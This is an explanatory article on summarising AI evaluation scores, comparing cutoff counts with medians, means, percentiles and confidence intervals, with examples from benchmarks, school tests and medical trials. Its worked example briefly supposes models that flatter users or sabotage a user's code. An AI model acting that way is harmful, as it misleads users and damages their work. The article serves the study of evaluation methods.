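# Reporting AI evaluation results: counts above a cutoff compared with medians, percentiles and confidence intervals

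## What does it mean to report results by a cutoff, and what are the alternatives?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks or conversations, and a grader (a person, or often another model) scores each result. The evaluators then publish a few numbers instead of the hundreds or thousands of individual scores. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, described this practice as common to most areas of the field. They added that researchers seldom explain how they turned the scores into those numbers, although the conclusions can depend heavily on the method.

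Reporting results by a cutoff, or threshold, means giving the number or share of scores at or above a chosen value. "The grader gave 12% of conversations a 7 or higher" is a threshold summary. The main alternatives are the mean, the median, percentiles and a plot of all the scores, and a confidence interval can accompany any of the numbers. Threshold summaries are popular because a percentage is easy to read and many decisions that follow an evaluation are yes or no. But two honest summaries of the same scores can lead to opposite conclusions.

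### Two models, twenty conversations each

Suppose evaluators test two models, A and B, for some bad behaviour. They hold 20 conversations with each model, and a grader scores every conversation from 1 (no sign of the behaviour) to 10 (an extreme case).

| Score | Model A: conversations | Model A: share at or below this score | Model B: conversations | Model B: share at or below this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
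| 1 | 6 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 55% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 0 | 70% | 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 0 | 70% | 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 0 | 70% | 7 | 85% |
| 7 | 2 | 80% | 2 | 95% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 1 | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 95% | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Each column of counts is a distribution, which shows how often each score occurs. Model A's distribution has two clumps, with fourteen conversations at 3 or below, six at 7 or above, and none in between. Model B's has a single clump around 5 and 6. Four common summaries of these scores follow.

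| Summary | Model A | Model B | Which model looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at 7 or above | 30% | 15% | A |
| Median | 2 | 5.5 | B |
| Mean | 3.7 | 5.35 | B |
| 90th percentile | 8 | 7 | A |

With the cutoff at 7, six of Model A's conversations count (30%) and three of Model B's do (15%), so Model A behaved severely badly twice as often. The percentages measure only how often this happened. Model A's figure would still be 30% if its fourteen low scores had all been 6s, or if its six high scores had all been 10s.

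The median is the middle score when the results are in order. With 20 results, it is usually taken as the point halfway between the 10th and 11th scores. Both are 2 for Model A, so its median is 2. For Model B they are 5 and 6, so its median is 5.5. It is therefore also true that in a typical conversation Model A hardly showed the behaviour and Model B showed a moderate amount of it.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. Model A scored 74 points over 20 conversations, for a mean of 3.7, and Model B scored 107, for a mean of 5.35. The mean measures the amount of the behaviour per conversation, assuming that every step on the scale matters equally. A grader who thinks the step from 6 to 7 is much more serious than the step from 1 to 2 has reason to distrust the mean.

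A percentile is the score below which a stated percentage of results fall. That definition is a little loose for a small data set with many ties, so statisticians apply a rule. With 20 scores, the nearest-rank rule sets the 90th percentile at the 18th score from the bottom (90% of 20), which is 8 for Model A and 7 for Model B. Many software packages interpolate between neighbouring scores instead and would give 8.1 for Model A. The 90th percentile is roughly where the worst tenth of conversations begins, and Model A's worst tenth is worse than Model B's.

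A is the worse model by two of the four summaries and B is worse by the other two, even though all four are calculated correctly. Which ranking should matter depends on the harm. If the behaviour is mild flattery, a model that flatters a bit in every conversation may well do more damage than one that rarely flatters. If the behaviour is sabotaging a user's code, most people would prefer the model that never scored above 8 to the one that scored a 9 and a 10. An evaluator who publishes only one of the four numbers in effect chooses the ranking for the reader.

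### The whole curve, outliers and chance

Instead of choosing a single cutoff, a report can give the share of results at or below every possible cutoff, as the "at or below" columns in the table above do. A graph of those shares is a cumulative curve, and readers can use it to find the share of results above or below any cutoff. Model A's curve is at 70% for a score of 6, so 30% of its results are 7 or above. The curve also shows percentiles. Model A's first reaches 90% or more at a score of 8, so its 90th percentile is 8. However, a curve takes up more space than a single number and does not fit in a headline.

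Summaries also differ in how much one extreme result can change them. Suppose someone mistypes Model A's single 10 as 100. The mean jumps from 3.7 to 8.2, while the median stays at 2. A robust statistic is one that a few extreme results cannot change much, and the median is the standard example. The share above a cutoff is also robust, since one conversation out of 20 can change it by at most 5 percentage points, whatever its score. Robustness is an advantage when measuring speeds and costs, which have no upper limit.

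Scores also vary by chance, so another 20 conversations with the same models would have produced somewhat different results. A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would cover the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. One general method is the bootstrap, which draws 20 scores at random from the 20 observed ones, putting each score back after drawing it, recomputes the summary, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the summary varies. For the share of scores at 7 or above, the bootstrap gives intervals of roughly 10% to 50% for Model A and 0% to 30% for Model B. (Other formulas give somewhat different ranges.) On this evidence, Model A's true rate of severe cases may not be higher than Model B's.

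Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, describes the dominant practice as giving one accuracy figure per model and declaring the higher one better. Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam. After adjusting for the 36 possible pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly account for them.

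Developers sometimes report an interval with a score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, reports a score of 161.98 on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 158.20 to 169.00. Claude Opus 5's score of 160.73 falls within that range. An interval reflects only the sources of variation that its method lets vary. Anthropic calculated this one by refitting the index on random subsets of the benchmarks, so it mostly reflects how much the score depends on which benchmarks are included.

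### Graded data and pass/fail data

How much information a cutoff discards depends on the kind of score it is applied to. Some results are pass or fail by nature, such as whether a multiple-choice answer is right or whether a program compiles. Others come in degrees. Burnell and colleagues give speed, output quality and total reward as examples, and cost and a grader's marks out of ten are others.

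When each item is scored pass or fail, the pass rate preserves the full distribution of scores. If a model passed 6 of 20 items, its scores are six ones and fourteen zeros. But if items are graded on a scale, counting the scores above a cutoff discards how far each one was above or below it.

A pass rate can still mislead, because it leaves out which items failed. Burnell and colleagues give the example of an older system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong for 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Pooling the groups, rather than using a cutoff, hid this difference. The remedy is to report results for each group, because a median or percentile for the pooled results would hide it too.

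Many AI tests mix the two kinds of data, and *KernelBench* (2025) is a clear case. It asks language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out the heavy arithmetic on a graphics processor. A kernel either computes the right answer or it does not, which is pass/fail. Its speedup, the running time of a standard version divided by the running time of the new one, is graded. The benchmark combines them in one metric:

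$$fast_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{kernel } i \text{ is correct and its speedup exceeds } p]$$

The metric is the share of the N tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as the standard one. At p = 0 every correct kernel counts, so the metric is a plain pass rate and loses no information about correctness. At p = 1 it becomes a cutoff on graded data, and a kernel that is 1% faster counts the same as one that is fifty times faster. *KernelBench* also notes that varying p captures the distribution of speedups. Plotting the metric against p gives the cumulative curve again, except that it shows the share of tasks above each speedup instead of the share at or below it.

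Evaluators can sometimes choose whether a result is pass/fail or graded. When Anthropic tested whether its models could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), it gave half a mark for partial control of the program and a full mark for running arbitrary code, rather than scoring each attempt as a success or failure. Repeating a pass/fail task also produces a graded result, such as the success rate over six attempts, and someone may then apply a cutoff to that rate.

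### Where AI reports use cutoffs

Cutoffs on grader scores are common in safety testing. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool for automated tests of model behaviour, reports an elicitation rate, which is the share of test conversations that score 7 out of 10 or higher. Other cutoffs are required success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task can be, in hours of human expert work, before a model's predicted chance of success drops to 50% or 80%. Some cutoffs represent human performance. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic compared the model's best kernel speedup of 399 times with marks of 4, 200 and 300 times, which it equated with one, eight and forty hours of human work. Medals are cutoffs too, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported gold-medal performance for a model that scored 35 points out of 42 at the International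 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *KernelBench* and its successors use minimum speedups as cutoffs.

Calling the Olympiad result a gold medal is accurate, but it leaves out the score and the rank. The models scored 35 out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold that year, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Astonishing’: AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold Medals* (2025). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, noted that 26 contestants scored higher and that the cutoff changes with the difficulty of the exam. In 2024 it was 29.

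Papers on kernels increasingly report several summaries together. *D2K-Bench* (2026) gives the share of tasks with speedups above each of three cutoffs, 1, 1.5 and 2. *HPC-Bench* (2026), which covers programs for supercomputing, reports the chance of meeting a speedup cutoff separately from the size of the best speedup, and plots both as the cutoff rises. *AscendGYM* (2026) reports both the *KernelBench* metric and the geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product of N speedups, so a doubling and a halving cancel out. *HTAM* (2026) adds the median, the maximum and percentiles. Summaries based on the size of the speedup also require a rule for scoring failures. When a model fails to improve on the standard program, *AscendGYM* keeps the standard program and records a speedup of 1. *HPC-Bench* records 0 for an incorrect program, and a single 0 would make a geometric mean 0.

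The benchmark MLE-bench provides a real counterpart to Models A and B. It enters AI agents in past machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle and compares them with the human teams on the leaderboard. *MLEvolve* (2026) summarises its MLE-bench results both by cutoffs (the share of contests with a medal, or with a better result than half the humans) and by a graded measure, the average share of human competitors the agent beat. This measure is often called a leaderboard percentile, but it differs slightly from the 90th percentile above, which is a point within a model's own scores, because it locates one submission among the human entries.

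*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that counts above a cutoff and averages can rank agents differently. The study ran a baseline agent and a variant named Fusion, which merges several candidate programs into one, 51 times each across 17 contests. The baseline won six golds and Fusion three, but Fusion had the higher mean leaderboard percentile, 47.2 to 36.9. This is partly because eleven of the baseline's submissions were invalid and scored zero, compared with two of Fusion's. A ranking by golds also depends on only a few contests. Across all six agents in the study, twelve of the 17 contests produced no golds, and one contest with only 50 teams produced 17 of the 31 golds.

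Ko and colleagues chose the percentile as their main measure, though they note that it can exaggerate small differences where human scores bunch together. In one contest, accuracy of 0.964 put a submission at the 6th percentile and accuracy of 0.990 put it at the 47th. Fusion's lead is also not secure. In another set of runs, with twelve hours per contest instead of eight, it shrank to 2.1 points, less than its standard error of 3.1 (the typical size of chance variation in such an estimate).

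## How does a cutoff change a comparison between two models?

Moving the cutoff can change how far apart two models seem to be, and sometimes which looks worse. Both happen with Models A and B from the previous section. The table shows the share of each model's 20 conversations that scored at or above each of four neighbouring cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Model A | Model B | Which model looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
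| 5 | 30% | 75% | B |
| 6 | 30% | 50% | B |
| 7 | 30% | 15% | A |
| 8 | 20% | 5% | A |

Model A's share stays at 30% for cutoffs of 5, 6 and 7, because none of its conversations scored 4, 5 or 6. The ranking reverses only because seven of Model B's conversations scored exactly 6, so they count when the cutoff is 6 but not when it is 7. A reader who sees only "30% against 15%" cannot tell that a cutoff one point lower would have reversed the ranking.

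### When the ranking can reverse

The ranking reverses where the two cumulative curves cross. 70% of Model A's conversations and 50% of Model B's score 5 or lower, so Model B has a larger share above 5. The figures for a score of 6 or lower are 70% and 85%, so Model A has a larger share above 6. Counting conversations at or above a cutoff makes B look worse at every cutoff from 2 to 6 and A look worse at every cutoff from 7 to 10.

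If the curves never cross, no cutoff can reverse the ranking. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. Write $S_X(c)$ for the share of model X's scores at or above a cutoff c. Model X dominates model Y if

$$S_X(c) \ge S_Y(c) \text{ for every } c, \text{ and } S_X(c) > S_Y(c) \text{ for at least one } c.$$

The dominant model's median, mean and percentiles also cannot be lower than the other model's. This holds for the mean because, on a scale from 1 to 10, the mean equals 1 plus the sum of the shares at or above each cutoff from 2 to 10. These nine shares add up to 2.70 for Model A and 4.35 for Model B, so their means are 3.70 and 5.35.

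So the mean combines threshold summaries, one for each step of the scale, with equal weight. A single cutoff puts all the weight on one step. Someone who thinks the step from 6 to 7 is five times as serious as the others can give it five times the weight. If one model dominates, every weighting gives the same ranking. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weighting, and the evaluator has to argue for a particular one.

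Chance can also make curves cross. Two samples of 20 conversations from the same model would usually produce curves that cross somewhere, most easily at the ends of the scale, where one or two conversations can determine which curve is higher. In the example, chance could easily produce the 15-point gap at a cutoff of 7 but would be unlikely to produce the 45-point gap at a cutoff of 5.

### Why the size of a change depends on the cutoff

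Even when it is clear which model is worse, the size of the difference depends on the cutoff. Suppose the developer updates Model B, and the update makes every conversation exactly one point worse. The new version will look the same as the old one or worse at every cutoff.

| Cutoff | Old Model B | New Model B | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 90% | 15 |
| 6 | 50% | 75% | 25 |
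| 7 | 15% | 50% | 35 |
| 8 | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| 9 | 0% | 5% | 5 |

In every row, the rise is the share of old conversations that had scored one point below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 7, the rate of bad behaviour more than triples because seven conversations had scored 6. With a cutoff of 9, one conversation in twenty crosses it.

The same reasoning works for scores that can take any value. Let F(c) be the share of scores below c, and let f(c) be the density at c, meaning how thickly the scores are packed there. If every score rises by a small amount d, the scores that newly pass are the ones that lay between c − d and c. Therefore

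$$\text{change in share} = F(c) - F(c-d) \approx d \cdot f(c).$$

The shift d is the real change in the model. The density f(c) depends on where the evaluator put the cutoff.

In a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two thirds of scores lie within one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of the mean. If every score rises by 0.2 standard deviations, the share above a cutoff at the old mean goes from 50% to 57.9%. The share above a cutoff two standard deviations above the old mean goes from 2.3% to 3.6%.

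The share above the cutoff rose by 7.9 percentage points when the cutoff was at the centre, about six times the 1.3-point rise when it was in the tail. The relative increase was larger in the tail, at 58% compared with 16% at the centre. The tail result can be accurately reported as "severe cases up by more than half" or "severe cases up by about one percentage point", so someone could pick the cutoff and wording that suit a conclusion.

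### Evidence from school tests

Most of the detailed evidence on this problem comes from American schools. From 2002, the No Child Left Behind Act judged schools largely by the percentage of pupils who scored at or above a "proficient" mark. Ho (2008), in *The problem with “proficiency”*, argued that this percentage gives a limited and unrepresentative picture of trends in test scores and of gaps between groups of pupils. REL Midwest's *Knowing Who Is Proficient Isn't Always Sufficient*, a guide for educators that draws on a 2009 talk by Ho, gives the example of a school in which every pupil improves by the same amount. The percentage proficient rises by 5 points with one cutoff and by 17 with another.

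In *Scale Score Magic!*, Eduwonkette (2008), a blogger for the newspaper Education Week, compared New York State's 2007 and 2008 English results in three grades. The average score had risen by 2 points, or about 0.05 standard deviations, in each grade.

| Grade | Change in average score | Change in share proficient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2 points | +3 percentage points |
| 5 | +2 points | +9.5 percentage points |
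| 8 | +2 points | −0.9 percentage points |

In eighth grade, the average score rose while the share of proficient pupils fell. Across the whole state, the average stayed at 661, but the share of pupils who were proficient rose from 68% to 71%.

Eduwonkette attributed the fifth-grade jump to a cutoff that happened to fall where many pupils scored. That can explain only part of it. The density of a normal distribution is never more than about 0.4 per standard deviation, so a uniform shift of 0.05 standard deviations can raise the share above a cutoff by at most 2 percentage points. For that shift to produce a rise of 9.5 points, the density of scores around the cutoff would have to be nearly five times the peak of a normal distribution. In eighth grade the share proficient fell, which a uniform improvement cannot cause whatever the shape of the distribution. Either pupils at different levels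 must have changed by different amounts, or the coarseness of the score scale distorted the percentages.

When pupils' scores change by different amounts, the average and the pass rate can move in opposite directions. The Shanker Institute's *A Below Basic Understanding Of Proficiency* gives an invented example with five pupils a year and a cutoff of 60. The share proficient rises from 40% to 60%, although three of the five score lower than the previous year's pupils and the average falls. The percentage can also stay the same while many scores change. In another of REL Midwest's examples, 24% of pupils are proficient in both years, but by the second year many of them have moved far ahead and a larger number of other pupils have fallen behind.

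Comparisons of gaps over time are even less reliable, because the gap in percentages above a cutoff can grow or shrink even when everybody improves equally. *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs* (Holland, 2002) distinguishes two ways of measuring the gap between a pair of cumulative curves, formally called cumulative distribution functions (CDFs). The vertical distance between the curves is the difference in the percentages above a given cutoff. The horizontal distance is the difference in scores at a given percentile, such as the median. Using a simple model in which each curve moves a little to the left or right, Holland showed that the two measures can easily give contradictory results about whether a gap is growing, and illustrated this with real national test data.

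The density formula explains why. Suppose a stronger and a weaker group both improve by d. The stronger group's share above the cutoff rises by about d times its density there, and the weaker group's share by d times its own. So

$$\text{change in the gap} \approx d\,[f_{\text{strong}}(c) - f_{\text{weak}}(c)].$$

When two groups' scores rise by the same amount, the gap in scores stays the same, but the gap in the percentages above the cutoff shrinks if the cutoff lies where the weaker group is more concentrated and grows if it lies where the stronger group is. In REL Midwest's example, with a cutoff near the weaker group's peak, that group's percentage rises by 10 points and the stronger group's by 3, so the gap narrows by 7 points. With a cutoff near the stronger group's peak, the rises are 4 and 10 points, and the gap widens by 6. The same thing can happen in a report that uses only pass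 rates to judge whether one AI developer is catching up with another when both have improved their models.

Plotting the whole curves is a good way to check. *Testing Experts Develop New Method of Presenting Achievement-Gap Data* (Olson, 2002) describes how Holland, who called the method "truth in gaps", used it to compare the fourth-grade mathematics scores of children poor enough to qualify for free school lunches with those of other children in one state. Between 1996 and 2000, the share below the "basic" level fell from more than half to about 40% in the poorer group, and from about 23% to about 15% in the other. The gap in scores at the 30th percentile narrowed from 26 points to 20. The narrowing was probably real, because it appeared along the scale and not only at one cutoff.

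The problem remains when a measure of pupils' progress still depends on a cutoff. Several states gave schools credit for pupils who were "on track" to become proficient. Ho, Lewis and Farris (2009), in *The Dependence of Growth-Model Results on Proficiency Cut Scores*, studied a simple version of this rule, which assumes that a pupil will gain as many points by next year as they have gained since last year. Two pupils might both score 475 this year, when next year's cutoff is 550. The one who scored 350 last year gained 125 points, so their projected score is 600 and they count as on track. The one who scored 425 gained 50, so their projected score is 525 and they do not count.

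Ho and colleagues then varied the cutoffs, from lenient ones that about 90% of pupils would pass to strict ones that about 30% would pass. Plausible alternative cutoffs changed the share of pupils on track by more than 20 percentage points and reversed the official verdict on more than 40% of schools. Because the cutoffs were hypothetical and the rule was simplified, these figures show how much the choice of cutoff can matter, but not how many schools actually received the wrong verdict.

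### How much information a cutoff discards

Counting scores above a cutoff also makes a real difference harder to detect. Suppose two models' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and one model's scores are higher by a small amount d. An evaluator could estimate d from the difference between the two means, or from the difference between the shares of each model's scores that are above a cutoff (a later section explains how).

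Two things determine how well the second method works. One is how much the share moves when the scores shift, which is d times the density at the cutoff. The other is how much the share varies by chance. For n conversations its variance is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share above the cutoff. Comparing the precision of the two methods gives the fraction of the information that the counts keep:

$$E(z) = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\,[1-\Phi(z)]}$$

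Here z is the distance of the cutoff from the mean in standard deviations, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of it. When the cutoff is at the mean, the height is 0.399 and half the area lies on each side, so E is 0.399² divided by 0.25, or about 0.64 (exactly 2/π).

| Position of the cutoff | Share of scores above it | Information kept | Pass/fail results needed to match 100 full scores |
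|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| One standard deviation above | 16% | 44% | 228 |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.3% | 13% | 763 |

An evaluator who compares means needs about 390 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations with the usual 5% significance test. Counting conversations above a cutoff two standard deviations above the mean raises that to about 3,000. This matters for tests of rare, severe behaviour, where the cutoff is often far out in the tail.

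Psychologists have known about this loss for decades. In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, Cohen (1983) calculated the effect of splitting one of two correlated variables at its mean. The split reduced statistical power as much as discarding 38% of the cases under representative conditions, and splitting both variables was equivalent to discarding 60%. Splits further from the mean lost more power. (The abstract gives the share of explained variance that remains after one split as 0.647. This looks like a slip for 0.637, which is 2/π and whose square is the abstract's figure of 0.405 for two splits.) Fedorov, Mannino and Zhang (2009), in *Consequences of Dichotomization*, found the same minimum loss of 36% for normal data.

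How much a cutoff matters in practice depends on the size of the effect. Cohen accepted that with large samples or strong correlations, a result may remain statistically significant after the data are split at a cutoff. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a survey study, reports both the full five-point answers and the share of people who chose the top answer, "extremely", and the effect was large enough for either method to detect. But it also notes that the share choosing the top answer stays the same if someone moves from "somewhat" to "very".

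In the blog post *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, Erik (2026) described a comparison of 21,435 randomised medical trials from a paper written with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. About a third of the trials (7,224) had a numerical main outcome, and the other 14,211 had a yes/no outcome. The yes/no trials had more participants on average, but they also had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The three researchers concluded that trial designers enlarge their samples to make up for the poorer information, but not by enough. Some of the outcomes, such as death, were yes/no by nature, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cutoffs, but it suggests that people who use yes/no outcomes tend to underestimate how much data they need.

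The formula measures how well a cutoff detects a shift, but two distributions can differ in other ways, as a commenter named Mathias pointed out under the post. Suppose both have a mean of zero, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 2. Comparing the means will find no difference, however many results there are. The shares below −0.5 are 31% and 40%, a difference that about 440 results per group would usually reveal. Only 2.3% of the first distribution is above 2, compared with 16% of the second. So although a count in the tail is an inefficient way to detect a general shift, it can reveal a difference in extreme cases that the means don't show. Erik agreed, and added that the context determines whether such a difference counts as real or spurious. For dangerous behaviour by an AI model, evaluators may be worried about exactly this wider spread.

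An evaluator who distrusts the mean because the steps on a grader's scale may be unequal can use a rank test, such as the Mann–Whitney test, instead of a cutoff. Rank tests use only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. For a shift in normal data, they are about 95% as efficient as a comparison of means, while the best possible cutoff is 64% as efficient.

### Ties on coarse scales

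The formulas so far assume that scores can take any value. Graders usually give whole numbers, so many scores are tied, and counting or excluding those exactly at the cutoff can reverse a comparison. In the example, 50% of Model B's conversations scored "6 or higher" but only 15% scored "higher than 6". Model A's share is 30% either way, so Model B has the larger share under the first wording and Model A has the larger share under the second.

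School tests also have this problem, even though their scales are finer than those of most AI graders. Ho and Yu, in *Descriptive Statistics for Modern Test Score Distributions*, examined 504 score distributions from state tests taken in 2010 and 2011. Outside Colorado, which used an unusual scoring method, the tests had between 28 and 93 possible scores. In some distributions from New York and Texas, more than 10% of pupils had the top score, so the 90th and 95th percentiles were the same. The test with only 28 possible scores was New York's fifth-grade English test, on which the share of pupils rated proficient had jumped by 9.5 percentage points two years earlier. Such a coarse scale could help explain the jump, though the 2010 figure doesn't prove that it does.

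Trends become especially unreliable if the scale converts correct answers into points differently from one year to the next. States' conversions change slightly with each new test. Suppose the cutoff is 650, and 30 correct answers are worth 649 points one year and 651 the next. If 4% of pupils get exactly 30 answers right each year, that group fails in the first year and passes in the second, so the pass rate can rise by around 4 points without any real improvement.

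Using data from 16 US states, Yee and Ho (2015), in *Discreteness Causes Bias in Percentage-Based Comparisons*, found that this effect was strong enough to reverse the apparent direction of change in a substantial number of actual tests. Lu (2017), in *Variability in Percentage Above Cut Scores Due to Discreteness in Score Scale*, found the distortion most serious for short tests with many pupils but few questions near the cutoff.

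According to Yee and Ho, the bias can affect any comparison in which the scale divides one set of results differently from the other. This would include a comparison of two AI models if the evaluators changed the grader or its instructions between evaluations. A new grader might give a 7 to conversations that the old one would have given a 6, and on a ten-point scale, a third of the results can have the same score.

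The way ties at a cutoff are counted can change the result for most of the models in a study. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether models' stated confidence is related to whether their answers are right. Thirty-three models answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions each and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for every answer. The screening method requires each answer to be classed as high or low confidence, so an earlier draft of the paper split each model's answers at that model's median confidence. When ties at the median counted as high, 31 of the 33 models passed the screen, but when they counted as low, 28 failed.

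Ties had so much influence because the models kept giving the same few high numbers. The typical model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. If answers tied with the median count as low, at least half of all answers are low. One of the screen's rules fails a model that has low confidence in half or more of its correct answers, provided there are enough correct answers to be sure. Most answers were correct, so this split pushed models towards failing, regardless of how informative their confidence was.

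Cacioli replaced the median split with fixed cutoffs. This removed the problem with the median, but the results still depended on the cutoff. At 50, nearly every answer counts as confident, including the wrong ones, and 24 of the 33 models fail. At 90 and 95, where the models' answers fall on both sides of the cutoff, 28 or 29 pass. At 100, most models fail because most of their correct answers fall below the cutoff. Ties matter much less at a cutoff where few scores lie. Counting answers with a confidence of exactly 50 as low instead of high changed the verdict on only one of the 33 models.

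## Can a pass mark make steady progress look like a sudden jump?

Yes, and the effect is strongest when a task has many steps and an attempt passes only if every step is right. This puts the cutoff at the top of the scale, so an attempt with nine of ten steps right gets the same mark as one with none. A model can improve steadily at the steps for a long time while its pass rate barely rises, and then the pass rate climbs quickly.

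### How small errors multiply

Suppose a task has k steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting every step right is then

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^k.$$

| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right out of 10 | Pass rate, 10 steps | Pass rate, 100 steps |
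|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 37% |

Progress is steady over the first four rows, with the error rate halving each time (40%, 20%, 10%, 5%). Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% adds two correct steps but only 10 points to the ten-step pass rate, while raising it from 80% to 99% adds slightly fewer correct steps but 80 points. With any cutoff, the pass rate changes most when many attempts fall just below it. At 60% accuracy, 4% of attempts fail by exactly one step, compared with 39% at 90% accuracy.

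### When errors are not independent

If errors on different steps aren't independent, step accuracy alone doesn't determine the pass rate. With ten steps and 95% accuracy on each, the pass rate could be as high as 95%, if all the errors fall in the same few attempts, or as low as 50%, if no attempt contains more than one. If errors are independent, it is about 60%. Differences in difficulty between tasks also affect the pass rate. If a model gets every step right on half the tasks and 80% of steps right on the other half, its average step accuracy is 90% and its pass rate is about 55%, compared with 35% if its step accuracy were 90% on every task.

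An exact version of the formula doesn't assume the steps are independent. It multiplies the chance of getting the first step right by the chance of getting the second right after a correct first step, and so on. The result depends on how accurate the model is at each step when it has made no mistakes yet.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, showed why this differs from average accuracy. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as they were given words, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns, even for the best model, fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. The researchers then varied the share of wrong answers in the conversation history, and the models did worse at turn 100 when that share was higher.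 Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. The extra errors that follow a first mistake lower average step accuracy but not the pass rate, because the attempt has already failed. Putting the average into the formula would therefore give too low a figure.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three models on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists, using about 200,000 prompts. The independent-error formula did not fit the data well. They had more success with a formula in which small, correlated errors build up inside the model until they cross a threshold, though it failed completely in one case. This formula predicts accuracy near 100% on short tasks and a decline on longer ones that eventually becomes slower than exponential. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) offers another reason for a slower decline. It argues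 that errors concentrate in a few key tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time), so a longer answer is much riskier only if it contains more key tokens.

The simple formula is therefore a good explanation of why pass rates can rise steeply and a poor way to calculate a particular one.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic was central to a well-known dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), when accuracy rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion.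 The finding worried safety researchers because dangerous abilities might also arrive without warning.

Wei and colleagues had accepted that requiring an exact match could hide gradual gains, but they thought this was "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because jumps also occurred on tasks where a model chooses from a few answers.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring explained much more than that. They took GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems and scored them in two ways. Accuracy, which requires every digit to be right, jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. Token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to correct the answer, improved smoothly. They explained the difference with the p-to-the-k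 formula, acknowledging in a footnote that its independence assumption is not true.

Schaeffer and colleagues also explained the jumps on multiple-choice tests. The usual score gives full marks if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and zero otherwise, so it is also a cutoff. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% goes from a score of 0 to 1. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right answer, the jumps they had identified disappeared.

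Their survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, also suggested that apparent jumps depend on the metric. In a hand-labelled list, emergent abilities appeared under only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, and two of those, exact match and the multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That percentage is weaker evidence than the rescoring because it would be high anyway if most of the tests used those two metrics.

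In the last part of the study, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models that nobody had considered emergent. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as network size increased, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. They produced another jump by counting a model as successful only if it classified every handwritten character in a set correctly. These experiments prove that the choice of metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this and added that nothing in the paper rules out real emergent abilities.

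### Too few test items, and too few models

A small test can also exaggerate a jump. At 60% accuracy per step, the ten-step pass rate is 0.6%. A test with 100 items would record no passes more than half the time, and it would take about 500 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A report based on the small test might well show 0% for this model and 11% for the next, making the ability seem to appear suddenly.

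Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems and found that even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance. Adding problems corrects the false zeros but doesn't change the shape of the curve, which still goes from 0.6% to 11% to 35%. Plotting the pass rate on a logarithmic scale helps with the shape, because the logarithm of p to the power k is k times the logarithm of p. But a logarithmic scale can't show a zero, so it is useful only if the test is large enough to avoid false zeros.

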